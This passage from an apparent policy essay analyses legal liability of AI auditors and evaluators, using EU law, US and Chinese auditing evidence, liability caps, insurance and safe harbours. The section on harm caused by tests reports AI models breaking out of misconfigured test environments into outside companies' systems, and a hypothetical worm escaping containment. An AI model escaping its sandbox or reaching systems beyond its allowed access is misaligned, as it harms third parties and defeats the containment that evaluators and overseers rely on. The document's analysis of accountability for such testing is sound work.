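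The directive has important gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised the planned EU liability rules for overlooking such financial and societal harms.

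Each country's law still governs claims against auditors. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. French victims of a careless AI auditor could cite the TÜV rulings, but courts in other countries might be less willing to hold the auditor liable.

### When the test itself causes the harm

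In 2026, misconfigured tests let AI models enter the computer systems of outside companies. Anthropic's models did so in several incidents, and the evaluator Irregular ran tests for Meta and Google with the same result. An outside company that sued would claim that whoever ran the test had put it in danger, rather than complain of a missed warning.

A duty is therefore easier to establish. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a similar example, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes the test environment. They think the developer could be liable for inadequate precautions. An evaluator that runs such a test should owe the same care to the people it endangers. The outside company might still have trouble recovering damages if its only loss was financial, because courts often restrict negligence claims for such losses.

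To decide who was careless, a court would need to know who did each part of the work. The word "misconfigured" doesn't identify who made the mistake. If Irregular designed the test environment and left an internet connection open, it would probably bear most of the fault. If Meta or Google supplied the faulty settings and Irregular had no reason to question them, the provider would bear most of it. The two could share the fault more evenly if the provider built the environment and the evaluator agreed to confirm that it was isolated. The same approach applies to the Anthropic incidents, whether Anthropic or a contractor set up the test.

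A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so Meta and Google would not automatically have to pay for Irregular's mistake. But American courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work, and a claimant could argue that testing a model's ability to break into computers qualifies. A provider can also be at fault itself, for example if it fails to tell the evaluator what the model can do or ignores an alert during the test.

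Causation is much simpler than in an ordinary audit case, because the claimant doesn't have to guess how managers would have responded to a warning. If the environment had been properly isolated, the model could not have reached the outside company. The defendants may argue that the outside company made the intrusion easier by leaving a known weakness unrepaired, which could reduce that company's damages. They can't blame the model for any of the harm, because a court can assign fault only to people and organisations.

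If the evaluator can't pay its share, the liability rule matters as it did in the $1 billion example. Joint liability would let the outside company collect its full damages from a provider that was also at fault. The EU directive wouldn't help the company, because only individuals can claim under it.

These incidents also complicate the case against indemnities. An evaluator may reasonably ask the provider to cover losses caused by faulty settings the provider supplied or by model abilities it concealed. Such an indemnity differs from one that covers the evaluator's own carelessness. The contract should therefore specify who sets the network limits, who confirms before each run that the environment is isolated, who monitors the model and who can stop the test.

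## Predicting how shared liability changes audits

Supporters of shared liability expect it to make auditors more careful. The effect depends on how much the auditor could lose, which may be far less than the harm. An auditor can also protect itself in ways that make nobody safer, such as turning away difficult clients.

### When extra testing pays for itself

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious flaw. An ordinary audit would miss the flaw 30% of the time, and $2 million of extra testing would cut this to 10%. If the auditor finds the flaw, the provider fixes it and nobody is hurt. If the auditor misses it, the flaw always causes the $1 billion loss from the earlier example.

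The extra testing cuts the expected loss from $15 million (5% × 30% × $1 billion) to $5 million. This saves society $10 million on average, five times the cost of the testing.

The auditor instead compares the $2 million with the fall in its own expected payments. If it owes damages whenever it misses a flaw, however careful it was, the testing saves it 1% (5% × 20%) of what it would have to pay after a miss.

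| Auditor's position | Payment after a miss | Expected saving if it pays for every miss | Expected saving if testing ends its liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has only $50 million to lose | $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.75 million |
| It owes a 10% share and can pay it | $100 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| It must pay $300 million because the provider can't pay | $300 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |

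The saving exceeds the $2 million cost only in the last row. An auditor that pays for every miss would buy the test only if it had more than $200 million at stake.

The right-hand column shows a negligence rule under which the extra testing counts as reasonable care. An auditor that runs the test then owes nothing, even if it misses the flaw. The test removes the auditor's whole expected liability, which is 1.5% of the payment (5% × 30%). This lowers the break-even point to about $133 million, but the auditor in the first two rows would still skip the test.

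*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) models several parties who contribute to one loss, each weighing its own costs against the share of the loss it will have to pay. If they are all strictly liable and split the damages, each takes too little care, because it pays for only a fraction of the harm its own carelessness adds. A negligence rule can correct this when the parties can pay, because a party that meets the standard of care owes nothing.

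The table assumes that victims always sue and win. If they succeeded only half the time, the $3 million saving would fall to $1.5 million and no longer cover the cost of the test. The $4.5 million saving would fall to $2.25 million, which would barely cover it.

An auditor also can't know in advance whether the provider will be able to pay. Under joint liability, an auditor with $300 million in assets would ultimately pay $100 million if the provider is solvent and $300 million if it isn't. Under the negligence rule, the test is worth buying once the chance of the provider failing to pay exceeds one in six. If the auditor pays for every miss, that chance has to exceed one in two. Joint liability therefore does little to encourage testing when the auditor is confident that the provider will be able to pay.

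### Why joint liability may not produce more care

Joint liability seems the best option in the table, since the auditor has the most to lose under it. Economists who model auditors have reached conflicting conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the auditor can change by working harder.

Chan and Pae (1998) found that replacing joint and several liability with proportionate liability can reduce the auditor's effort, which fits the table. But *An Analysis of Auditor Liability Rules* (Narayanan, 1994) showed that proportionate liability can also increase effort, because an auditor that works harder may be assigned a smaller share of the fault. Under joint liability with a bankrupt client, the auditor could owe all the damages however small its share.

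The running example can produce the same result. Suppose the provider is bankrupt and the auditor has $200 million. If the auditor misses the flaw, a court puts its fault at 20% if it skipped the test and 5% if it ran it. Under joint liability, the auditor pays $200 million for a missed flaw in both cases, and testing lowers its expected liability by $2 million, exactly what the test costs. Under proportionate liability, it pays $200 million without the test and $50 million with it. Testing then lowers its expected liability from $3 million to $0.25 million, a saving of $2.75 million, so the auditor has a stronger reason to test under the more lenient rule.

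That result requires a court that can tell how careful the auditor was, a condition that may matter for AI. In the model in *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes*, a proportionate rule that gives the auditor enough relief can lower the risk of missing fraud if the auditor only has to choose how hard to work, but not if the auditor must also interpret inconclusive evidence. AI auditors usually have to interpret inconclusive evidence, for example when a model behaves well but may have recognised the test.

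The client's behaviour can change too. Hillegeist (1999), in *Financial Reporting and Auditing under Alternative Damage Apportionment Rules*, modelled a company that chooses how honestly to report and an auditor that chooses how much effort to put into the audit. In such a model, moving to proportionate liability need not increase audit failures, even if the auditor works less, because the company's incentive to misreport may also fall. Judging a liability rule only by its effect on the auditor's effort can therefore be misleading.

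The auditor's wealth affects its incentives under either rule. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) treated an auditor's assets as a limit on what it can lose, so that a richer auditor has more reason to do good work. A firm with $50 million can lose only that amount even if it is jointly liable for $1 billion, as the first row of the table shows. An audit firm could weaken its own incentive by paying out its profits each year or by moving its AI work into a separate company with few assets.

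### Other responses to the threat of a lawsuit

An auditor that accepts more liability will want a higher fee. In the third row, if the auditor pays for every miss, it still has a 0.5% chance of missing a flaw and losing $300 million after the extra testing. That adds $1.5 million in expected damages to the $2 million cost of the test. The fee would have to cover this $3.5 million on top of the ordinary audit. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimated that an entire second-level audit would cost $1 million or more.

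Even that fee may be too low, because it accounts for the average damages but not the risk of ruin. If the firm did twenty such audits with independent risks, it would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one loss that took everything it owned. Its partners would probably demand more than the expected damages to accept that risk.

The accounting profession has long warned that heavy liability makes auditors reject risky clients. Laux and Newman (2010) tested this warning with a model in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*. In the model, an entrepreneur needs money from investors and can get it only with an audit. The auditor investigates the entrepreneur, then decides whether to accept the client and how thorough the audit should be.

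Laux and Newman found that the damages investors expect to receive affect auditors' refusals of clients differently from other litigation costs. If the auditor's damages rise, the auditor charges more. But investors know they can recover more after a bad audit, so they offer the entrepreneur cheaper finance, which pays for the higher fee. Laux and Newman call this the "triangle effect". Larger damages also lead to better audits, which make the project more valuable and the entrepreneur more eager to attract an auditor. As a result, auditors refuse good clients less often.

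Lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and lost reputation have the opposite effect, because the auditor bears these costs and investors receive nothing. Stricter liability usually increases both kinds of cost. In the model, auditors therefore refuse the fewest clients under moderate liability, and more when liability is very weak or very strong. The professional warning that stricter liability makes auditors refuse more clients is correct when liability is already strong, but not when it is very weak.

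An auditor that accepts a client can still protect itself by saying less. It can attach so many warnings to its report that no finding could contradict it, or decline to certify whenever it has doubts. An auditor that refused to certify any model in the example would never miss a flaw, but only 5% of the models have one, so 19 of every 20 refusals would be false alarms.

Lawsuits may also lead auditors to pay for harm they didn't cause. Suppose victims have a 20% chance of proving that the auditor was careless. If the auditor would owe only its own $100 million share, their claim is worth $20 million on average. Joint liability triples that to $60 million if the auditor would owe $300 million because the provider is bankrupt, even though the evidence is no stronger. An auditor that would not survive losing may settle for even more.

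Such settlements give auditors less reason to be careful if good auditors pay almost as much as bad ones. A Senate of Canada report on proportionate liability lists settlement and deterrence separately among the arguments for and against it. The distinction is useful because a rule can make auditors pay more without improving their audits.

Shared liability may lead some auditors to stop auditing altogether. METR, for example, charges developers nothing, so it can't raise its fee to cover expected damages. It may also need less legal pressure than a commercial firm. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, models an auditor that fears losing clients if the market thinks less of its ability, and finds that this fear alone gives it a reason to do better audits even though they cost more. The argument is weaker when clients want a lenient auditor.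 Heavy liability could drive out a careful non-profit whose influence depends on public trust, without making the remaining auditors more careful.

Shared liability can also weaken a provider's incentive to take precautions. If a provider can recover 10% of the loss from its auditor, a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm saves the provider only $9 million. The provider would then have a financial reason to skip the precaution if it cost $9.5 million. The effect is modest at a 10% share and much larger at 50%.

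A provider may also check less because it trusts the auditor to catch the flaws it misses. Checking that cuts the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2.5% prevents $7.5 million of expected harm when the auditor misses 30% of flaws, but only $2.5 million when the auditor misses 10%. Some reduction in the provider's effort is therefore reasonable. The reduction becomes dangerous when the provider overestimates the auditor, which is easy to do if the audit report doesn't state its assurance level clearly.

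### The American reform of 1995

The United States changed the liability rule for most federal securities cases at the end of 1995, so researchers could compare audits before and after. Under the *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, a defendant that knowingly broke the law is jointly and severally liable, while most other defendants owe only their own share. Congress titled the change "Reduction of Coercive Settlements", which reflects the complaint that joint liability made auditors settle weak claims.

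Under the Act, when a defendant goes bankrupt, the remaining defendants can owe up to 50% more than their own shares, and some investors of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth can still collect their full damages from any one of them. If the 50% provision applied to the auditor in the example, its $100 million share could grow to $150 million when the provider was insolvent. Under the negligence rule, the extra testing would then save it $2.25 million and be worth buying. Making an auditor cover part of the shortfall can therefore be enough to change its decision.

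The best-known study of audits after the reform looks at "going-concern" warnings, which auditors add to their reports when they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year. Researchers like this measure because they can compare the warnings with which companies later failed.

Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined audit reports on 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They found that auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble after the reform than before it, controlling for financial stress, company size, default on debts and the timing of the audit and the bankruptcy. This is consistent with auditors fearing lawsuits less and taking less care, or becoming less willing to upset clients.

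Another possible explanation is that auditors had been issuing some warnings to protect themselves, and issued fewer once the liability rule became milder. A sample of bankrupt companies can't separate the two explanations, because it leaves out companies that received a warning and survived. According to the researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy (2001), missed bankruptcies expose auditors to public and political scrutiny, and false alarms damage their reputation.

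Going-concern warnings are a rough measure of audit quality even without this problem. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of auditors' reporting decisions, notes that such warnings precede only about half of bankruptcies. It also cautions against treating each warning as proof of a good or independent auditor, since other things, including press coverage of the client, influence whether auditors issue one.

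Besides changing how damages are divided, the 1995 Act made securities suits harder to bring, protected some company forecasts, and wrote into law auditors' duty to assess whether a company can survive. The study can therefore show that auditors reported differently after the Act, but not how much of the difference came from proportionate liability.

A comparison of audits in the early 1990s with audits today would reflect several legal changes at once, including court decisions made after the Act. Srinivasan (2017) and his co-authors found that shareholders have brought fewer suits against auditors each year since the Act, that courts have dismissed more of them, and that recent settlements have been smaller. Better audits can't explain the whole decline, because the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Janus* narrowed who counts as having made a false statement, which significantly reduced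 auditors' exposure.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) compares American states that differ in how easily outsiders can sue an auditor for negligence and in how courts divide liability among several defendants. Auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to struggling clients from high-liability states than to similar clients from low-liability states. Together with the 1995 evidence, this makes it quite likely that legal exposure affects what auditors report. The comparison doesn't show that the additional warnings were correct, or that joint liability alone produced them.

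### What happens in the laboratory

Unlike a legislature, an experiment can change one rule and hold everything else constant. Dopuch, Ingberman and King (1997) ran experiments that compared joint and several liability with proportionate liability when a plaintiff bargains with several defendants. Their work is directly relevant to settlement pressure, but much less relevant to whether an auditor tests carefully, because the bargaining starts after the harm.

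*Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* examines a decision closer to the auditor's. In its two experiments, participants played audit sellers and chose how much effort to make and what fee to offer. More effort raised the direct cost of the audit and changed the expected cost of litigation. The researchers varied how hard it was to work out that expected cost.

Many sellers chose the wrong level of effort. As the litigation cost became more uncertain, many more of them offered fees below the average cost of the audit to them. The calculation at the start of this section assumes that the auditor knows the chance of a flaw, the damages and the law. The participants struggled with a much simpler problem, so a real auditor could charge too little for a risky audit, test too little, and not realize its mistake until it faces a claim.

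Laboratory participants risk small sums and have no licence or career to lose. Professional firms have lawyers and experience to help them estimate risks. But nobody has much experience of lawsuits over AI audits, so this mistake seems at least as likely there as in ordinary accounting.

### China's experience with joint liability

China moved in the opposite direction from the United States, towards enforcing joint liability against auditors. The best-known case is that of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which inflated its revenue and cash by a total of nearly 30 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. Mak and Loo (2021) report that a Guangzhou court ordered the company on 12 November 2021 to pay 55,326 investors 2.46 billion yuan (about $385 million).

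The court made the audit firm, Guangdong Zhengzhong Zhujiang, jointly liable for the entire sum, along with the company's controlling owners and some executives. HKU Business School's *集体诉讼制度首宗案例及其启示*, a commentary on the case, explains that the firm hadn't carried out basic audit procedures. But the court limited the joint liability of another 13 managers and directors to 20%, 10% or 5% of the damages, depending on their fault.

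Kangmei went through a restructuring in which new investors put in 6.5 billion yuan, and by late December 2021 the company had paid the award. This makes the case a less straightforward example of a rich auditor compensating investors. The audit firm lost its certification in July 2022, which put it out of business. Other auditors had good reason to be frightened, but the loss of certification may have frightened them as much as the damages.

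The judgment changed the behaviour of some people who feared similar claims. In *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应*, Li, Zhang and Shi (2022) found that significantly more independent directors, who sit on a company's board without managing it, resigned voluntarily in the month after the judgment. Resignations were more likely at companies with weak internal controls or a record of penalties or regulatory inquiries. Over four months, directors also withheld their approval in more votes.

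These directors responded in two of the ways that economists expect of auditors. Some left risky companies, and others challenged management more often. Those departures could leave the worst companies with less oversight. Directors aren't auditors, however, and they risk their personal savings rather than a firm's assets.

A study of an earlier case looks at auditors themselves. In August 2017 a Shanghai court made BDO China, the country's third-largest audit firm by revenue, jointly liable after a client, Shanghai DZH, inflated its 2013 profits. By January 2018, investors' claims had passed 380 million yuan, about a tenth of the firm's annual revenue.

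*Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* (Zheng, Zhang and Qi, 2020) compares the audits of listed companies in 2016 and 2017. It leaves out BDO's own clients, so the results reflect how other auditors reacted to the judgment. Afterwards, those auditors were less likely to give a clean report to companies with large accruals (the accounting adjustments that separate reported profit from cash). Unusual accruals, a common sign of manipulated profits, also shrank.

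The changes were larger in four provinces where courts had allowed investors to sue without waiting for a regulator's penalty or a criminal conviction. Auditors there faced a greater risk of being sued, so liability is a more plausible cause than a national trend in accounting. This is the most encouraging field evidence for shared liability, because auditors seem to have become more cautious and their clients' accounts seem to have improved too.

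This comparison still covers only two years. The four provinces were also more developed than most, and something else could have affected their companies in 2017. Smaller accruals are an indirect sign of honest accounts, whereas the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment showed directly whether auditors had reported truthfully.

Studies of China's revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, cover more years. Guo, Li and Wang (2024), in *法律基础建设与审计收费*, used data on listed companies from 2016 to 2021 and found that audit fees rose significantly. *Litigation Risk and Key Audit Matter Disclosures* (2025) found that fees and auditors' hours both rose, and that auditors changed how they presented "key audit matters", the issues they considered most important in an audit.

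The additional hours matter most here because they suggest that auditors did more work, whereas higher fees alone could compensate them for the risk of being sued. Neither figure shows whether auditors spent the extra time looking for fraud or building a file to protect themselves in court.

Besides imposing joint liability, the law increased fines, made auditors prove that they weren't at fault, and allowed an investor-protection body to sue for every affected investor who didn't opt out. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) uses Kangmei as one of three landmark scandals to illustrate wider reforms, including changes to the rules for independent directors. The joint-liability rule had existed for years with little effect, because investors rarely managed to bring a case. Easier lawsuits may therefore explain more of the change than the division of damages does.

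Critics in China object that courts apply the rule too bluntly. *证券虚假陈述案件中会计师事务所的民事责任问题研究*, by a research group at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that some judgments confuse the company's responsibility for its accounts with the auditor's responsibility for checking them. It also argues that courts have often imposed 100% joint liability without properly separating negligence from intent, although a judicial rule ties the compensation a negligent auditor owes to its degree of fault. The accounting profession's institute published the study on its website but said the views weren't its own.

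It can be hard to predict how much an auditor will be liable for. In May 2021, an appeal court cut the joint liability of another audit firm, Ruihua, from 100% of the damages to 15%. An auditor that can't predict whether a mistake will make it liable for all of the damages or a small fraction will struggle to decide how much testing is worthwhile.

### How well the evidence fits AI

Investors often sue a financial auditor because the company has no money left, which makes joint liability a serious threat to the auditor. *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2020) describes Nathan Lundstrom's finding that public inspection reports on faulty audits lead to more lawsuits once an event such as a bankruptcy has created grounds to sue.

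The largest AI providers are far richer than their auditors, so the auditor in the example would probably pay no more than its $100 million share, which is too little to make it buy the extra test. The financial evidence is therefore more relevant to small developers, which are more likely to fail after an accident and leave the auditor to pay the damages.

Once the loss reaches $3 billion, a 10% share is $300 million, so an auditor with $300 million would lose everything under either rule. In this example, joint liability can make the auditor pay more than proportionate liability would only when the loss is below $3 billion and the provider can't cover its own part.

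Suppose the loss were $50 billion, and a first $2 million test would prevent $500 million of expected harm. An auditor that had $300 million and was liable for every miss would buy the test, because it would cut the auditor's expected payments by $3 million. A second $2 million test that halved the remaining misses would prevent another $125 million of expected harm, but would cut the auditor's expected payments by only $0.75 million. The auditor would skip the second test, even though it would prevent far more harm than it cost, because the auditor can't pay out more than the $300 million it has.

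The victims of an AI disaster also differ from investors in that they don't generally finance the company being audited. In Laux and Newman's model, investors who expect compensation offer cheaper finance, which pays for the auditor's higher fee. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack can't offer the AI provider better terms in return for a stronger claim against the auditor. The provider would have to fund most of the higher fee itself, so larger damages could lead to more refusals in AI even where they would lead to fewer in finance.

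Auditors' refusals to take on work would matter more where an audit is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois. If liability deterred most of the few organisations able to do the work, a developer could end up with the least cautious firm still in the market, or with no auditor at all. Legislators would then face pressure to relax the audit requirement instead of the liability rule.

Unsettled standards cause a different problem, because negligence gives an auditor the strongest reason to test when it knows exactly which tests will satisfy a court. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for cooperation between AI companies and outside assessors as "nascent", and Raji and colleagues warn that unclear standards can make algorithmic audits unfocused and expensive. Suppose an auditor with $150 million at stake can run the $2 million test in the original example. If running the test is certain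 to end its liability, the auditor will buy it, because its expected liability falls by $2.25 million. If there is a 50% chance that a court will still find it careless after a miss, the saving falls to about $1.9 million, which is less than the test's price, so the auditor won't buy it.

Uncertainty can also lead an auditor to spend too much time on the wrong tests. The auditor may repeat every test that another firm has used, because a court might ask why it left one out, and then have no time for a new test that suits the model better. Financial auditors can learn from decades of cases which omissions courts punish, but AI auditors have almost no comparable record.

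This also makes the effects of a new rule difficult to measure. Thousands of listed companies publish accounts every year, and enough of them fail for researchers to compare auditors' warnings with what happened. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and disasters may be too rare to show which auditors were careful. A legislature that adopts shared liability could still learn something within a few years by recording audit hours, fees, refused clients and the proportion of qualified reports before and after the change. It would also need a second team to repeat a sample of the tests, because longer hours and more warnings could come either from better audits or from more frightened auditors.

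## Choosing caps, insurance, safe harbours and oversight of auditors

Joint liability helps victims most when the provider is bankrupt, but it does this by making the auditor pay for the provider's fault as well as its own. Legislators who want to keep careful auditors in business can cap what they owe, make them buy insurance, shield some parties from lawsuits, or rely less on lawsuits and more on inspectors. Each option has a drawback, usually that victims get less compensation or that someone has less reason to be careful.

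### Capping what an auditor owes

Section 323 of the German Commercial Code makes a careless financial auditor liable to the company it audited, up to a fixed sum for each audit. The government proposed tougher rules after Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft removed the cap entirely for gross negligence, though the injured party would have had to prove it. The German insurers' association, GDV (2021), asked for changes to the stricter liability. Parliament passed a milder version later that year:

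| Audited company | Cap for ordinary negligence | Cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Company with publicly traded securities | €16 million | None |
| Other bank or insurer | €4 million | €32 million |
| Any other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Austria's code, reproduced by JUSLINE, also varies the cap by client size, limiting a negligent auditor's liability to €2 million for a small or medium-sized company and €4 million for a large one.

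A cap limits the auditor's worst loss to a known amount, so an insurer can price the risk and a small firm can accept a risky client without staking everything it owns. But the German cap was designed for claims by the audited company. Kirscht treats claims by outsiders separately and finds that EU countries handle them very differently. If lawmakers copied section 323 into an AI law without mentioning outsiders, the auditor could be left exposed to the claims it fears most. If the cap did cover outsiders, they would have to share it. Suppose 400 people suffered the $1 billion loss from the earlier example. Under a $16 million cap, they would receive an average of $40,000 each from the auditor, against an average loss of $2.5 million.

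The European Commission's *Limitation of the civil liability of statutory auditors and audit firms* (2008) recommended that member states limit the liability of auditors of listed companies, except for intentional breaches. A state could set a maximum sum or a formula for calculating one, adopt proportionate liability, or let the company and its auditor agree a limit. The Commission was mainly worried about competition. Insurance Journal's *EU Seeks to Limit Auditor Liability to Boost Sector, Attract Insurance* (2008) quotes Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, as saying that unlimited liability with too little insurance was keeping new firms out of the international market and threatening those already in it.

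That argument has some force for AI, where there are even fewer auditors to choose from. It is also more speculative, because hardly anyone has sued an AI auditor yet.

Liability limits agreed between the auditor and the provider suit AI badly. The Commission envisaged such agreements for countries where only the audited company could sue the auditor. It wanted shareholders to approve them and courts to be able to review them. The victims of an AI accident are usually not parties to the contract, so the provider and auditor would be agreeing to limit other people's rights. The Commission also insisted that no limit should prevent injured parties from being "fairly compensated", which is hard to reconcile with a low cap when the provider is bankrupt.

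### A fixed sum or a multiple of the fee

A legislator could instead cap liability at, say, ten times the audit fee. This seems fair, since an auditor paid $100,000 for a narrow test would risk much less than one paid $3 million to examine a whole company. Australia lets professional bodies, including accountants' associations, set limits this way. However, those limits do not apply to claims for death and personal injury, which are a large part of what an AI regime has to deal with.

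A cap set as a multiple of the fee also penalises thorough work. In the earlier example, 5% of models have a serious flaw, and $2 million of extra testing cuts the chance of missing it from 30% to 10%. Suppose the auditor charges $1 million without the test and $3 million with it, and pays up to the cap whenever it misses a flaw.

- Without the test, the cap is $10 million and the expected payment is $150,000 (5% × 30% × $10 million).
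- With the test, the cap is $30 million and the expected payment is again $150,000 (5% × 10% × $30 million).

The test makes a miss a third as likely, but each miss costs the auditor three times as much, so the auditor's expected payment stays the same. An auditor could also reduce its exposure by charging less and doing less work.

A fixed cap avoids this, but it has to be high to encourage testing. Under a negligence rule in which the test counts as reasonable care, the auditor needs about $133 million at stake before the test pays for itself. The highest German cap for ordinary negligence is far below that. A cap above what the auditor owns changes little, since the auditor couldn't have paid more. So for most AI auditors today, a cap high enough to encourage expensive tests would offer little relief.

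If legislators want to cap liability, they should tie the cap to the size of the provider or the danger of the model, and remove it for gross negligence. An auditor that certified a live filter without looking at it would then risk unlimited liability, but the cap would still apply to an auditor that made an understandable mistake.

### Making auditors carry insurance

Victims benefit from a liability cap only if the auditor can pay up to it, so a law that sets a cap should normally require insurance for the same amount. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry. This lets victims receive compensation quickly, but a severe accident could still do far more damage than the insurance covers.

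Compulsory insurance would allow an audit firm with $50 million of its own to cover $150 million in liability, but it would also let insurers decide who can be an auditor. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that by the 1980s American makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment were struggling to afford or even find insurance, which he blames on the uncertainty of the liability system. If a law required an annual audit by an insured auditor and insurers refused to offer cover, a developer might have no way to comply. The law would need a fallback, such as a shared industry fund.

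In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that some insurers were starting to exclude AI-related harms from their policies while others were offering policies specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. These policies are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI, so they don't show whether an auditor could insure itself against a careless audit.

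Whether insurance leads to better audits depends on what the insurer can verify. Suppose a policy pays $150 million if the auditor negligently misses a flaw. Without the extra test, the insurer expects to pay $2.25 million (5% × 30% × $150 million). If the insurer can confirm that the auditor ran the test, it can take that sum off the premium, and the auditor will spend $2 million on testing to get the discount. If the insurer can't confirm this, it will charge the same premium either way, and the auditor will skip the test because the insurer covers its mistakes.

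An insurer could check whether a named test took place, but would find it much harder to judge whether it was the right test. It also has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit, and might settle for a checklist that looks good in court. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most likely to reduce the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less likely to help with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so this caution goes against their employer's commercial interest.

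Insuring the provider addresses the bankruptcy problem more directly. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy AI services to require frontier companies to have explicit cover for AI risks, and to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions. They expect businesses to prefer audited models once those businesses know which AI losses they would bear themselves. But the cover may be small compared with the possible harm. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and one of its sources put the figure much lower.

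### Protecting a certified provider

Ball would make audits voluntary and reward developers for accepting them. Private bodies licensed by a government commission would write safety standards, audit developers once a year and certify those that complied. While certified, a developer couldn't be sued in tort (the law of negligence and similar wrongs) for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

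The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm to outsiders from a model that escapes the developer's own systems, or claims under other laws, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.

Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as wrong to hold an AI developer responsible for everything people do with its models. Negligence law normally limits liability to foreseeable harm, but almost any human activity is a foreseeable use of general intelligence. Ball also worries that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, and that lawyers would sue whichever company had the most money.

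The main objection is that the provider is usually the party best able to prevent misuse. Unlike a phone company, which can't make its lines reject a fraudulent call, an AI provider can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and close suspicious accounts. In the invented case, the provider only had to restore a filter. A certified provider would save nothing in damages by taking a further precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected harm from misuse, unless failing to take it amounted to gross negligence.

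Kierans and colleagues prefer to compare AI companies to the operator of a nuclear plant, who stays liable for harm caused by intruders if the plant's security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The telephone comparison is reasonable for ordinary fraud, where a model adds little to what a criminal could already do. The nuclear comparison fits better when the model supplies a dangerous ability that the criminal couldn't easily get elsewhere.

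Ball also notes that only about half the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. This is a good argument for a compensation fund. A safe harbour without a fund would also avoid legal fees, but only because many victims would get nothing.

Ball's plan puts pressure on certifiers. If the commission finds that a certifier was negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier covered then loses its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. The plan would work best with many certifiers. If one covered most of the large developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose all of them to lawsuits. The law would also have to state whether revocation applied to harm that had already happened.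 If it did not apply, the people whose injuries exposed the negligent certifier would still have no claim against the developer.

Ball offers weaker versions too. Full protection could apply only up to a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer could have no protection, or courts could presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball would also accept such a presumption for all claims, though he expects that some companies would then not bother to join.

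Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has described a milder scheme. At an April 2025 event, Andrew Freedman of Fathom said that an optional certificate would help a developer show in a negligence case that it had met a standard of care, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. Freedman argued that it makes little sense for a jury to decide years later whether a developer had foreseen a risk. How well the certificate protects developers depends on how much weight it carries in court. California's SB 813 began with stronger protection but ended up making an audit relevant but not conclusive.

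The difference would matter in the invented case, where the provider released a product that failed the provider's own 99% rule. If the certificate were only evidence, the victims could use the test results to rebut it. Under Ball's full safe harbour, they would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and one engineer's mistaken change to a filter might not meet that standard.

### Protecting a good-faith auditor

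Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbour that would protect auditors and safety researchers, who usually have much less money than the developers they examine. Without it, auditors might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where their work matters most.

Some of the threat comes from the company being audited. A developer could sue an auditor whose honest report damaged its sales or share price. It could also close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service, since testing whether a model will help with a crime can look the same as seeking that help. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting people against both if they test under disclosed rules, report weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising in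 their contracts not to retaliate.

Protecting auditors from the provider's lawsuits doesn't harm victims and makes critical reports more likely, so legislators have little reason to withhold this protection. Protecting auditors from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify. Brundage and colleagues accept it in some cases, as long as the developer or the auditor remains liable for harm within the scope of the audit. A law could meet that condition by keeping the provider fully liable and excusing an auditor that followed recognised best practice. The auditor in the invented example, which certified a filter it never checked, wouldn't qualify.

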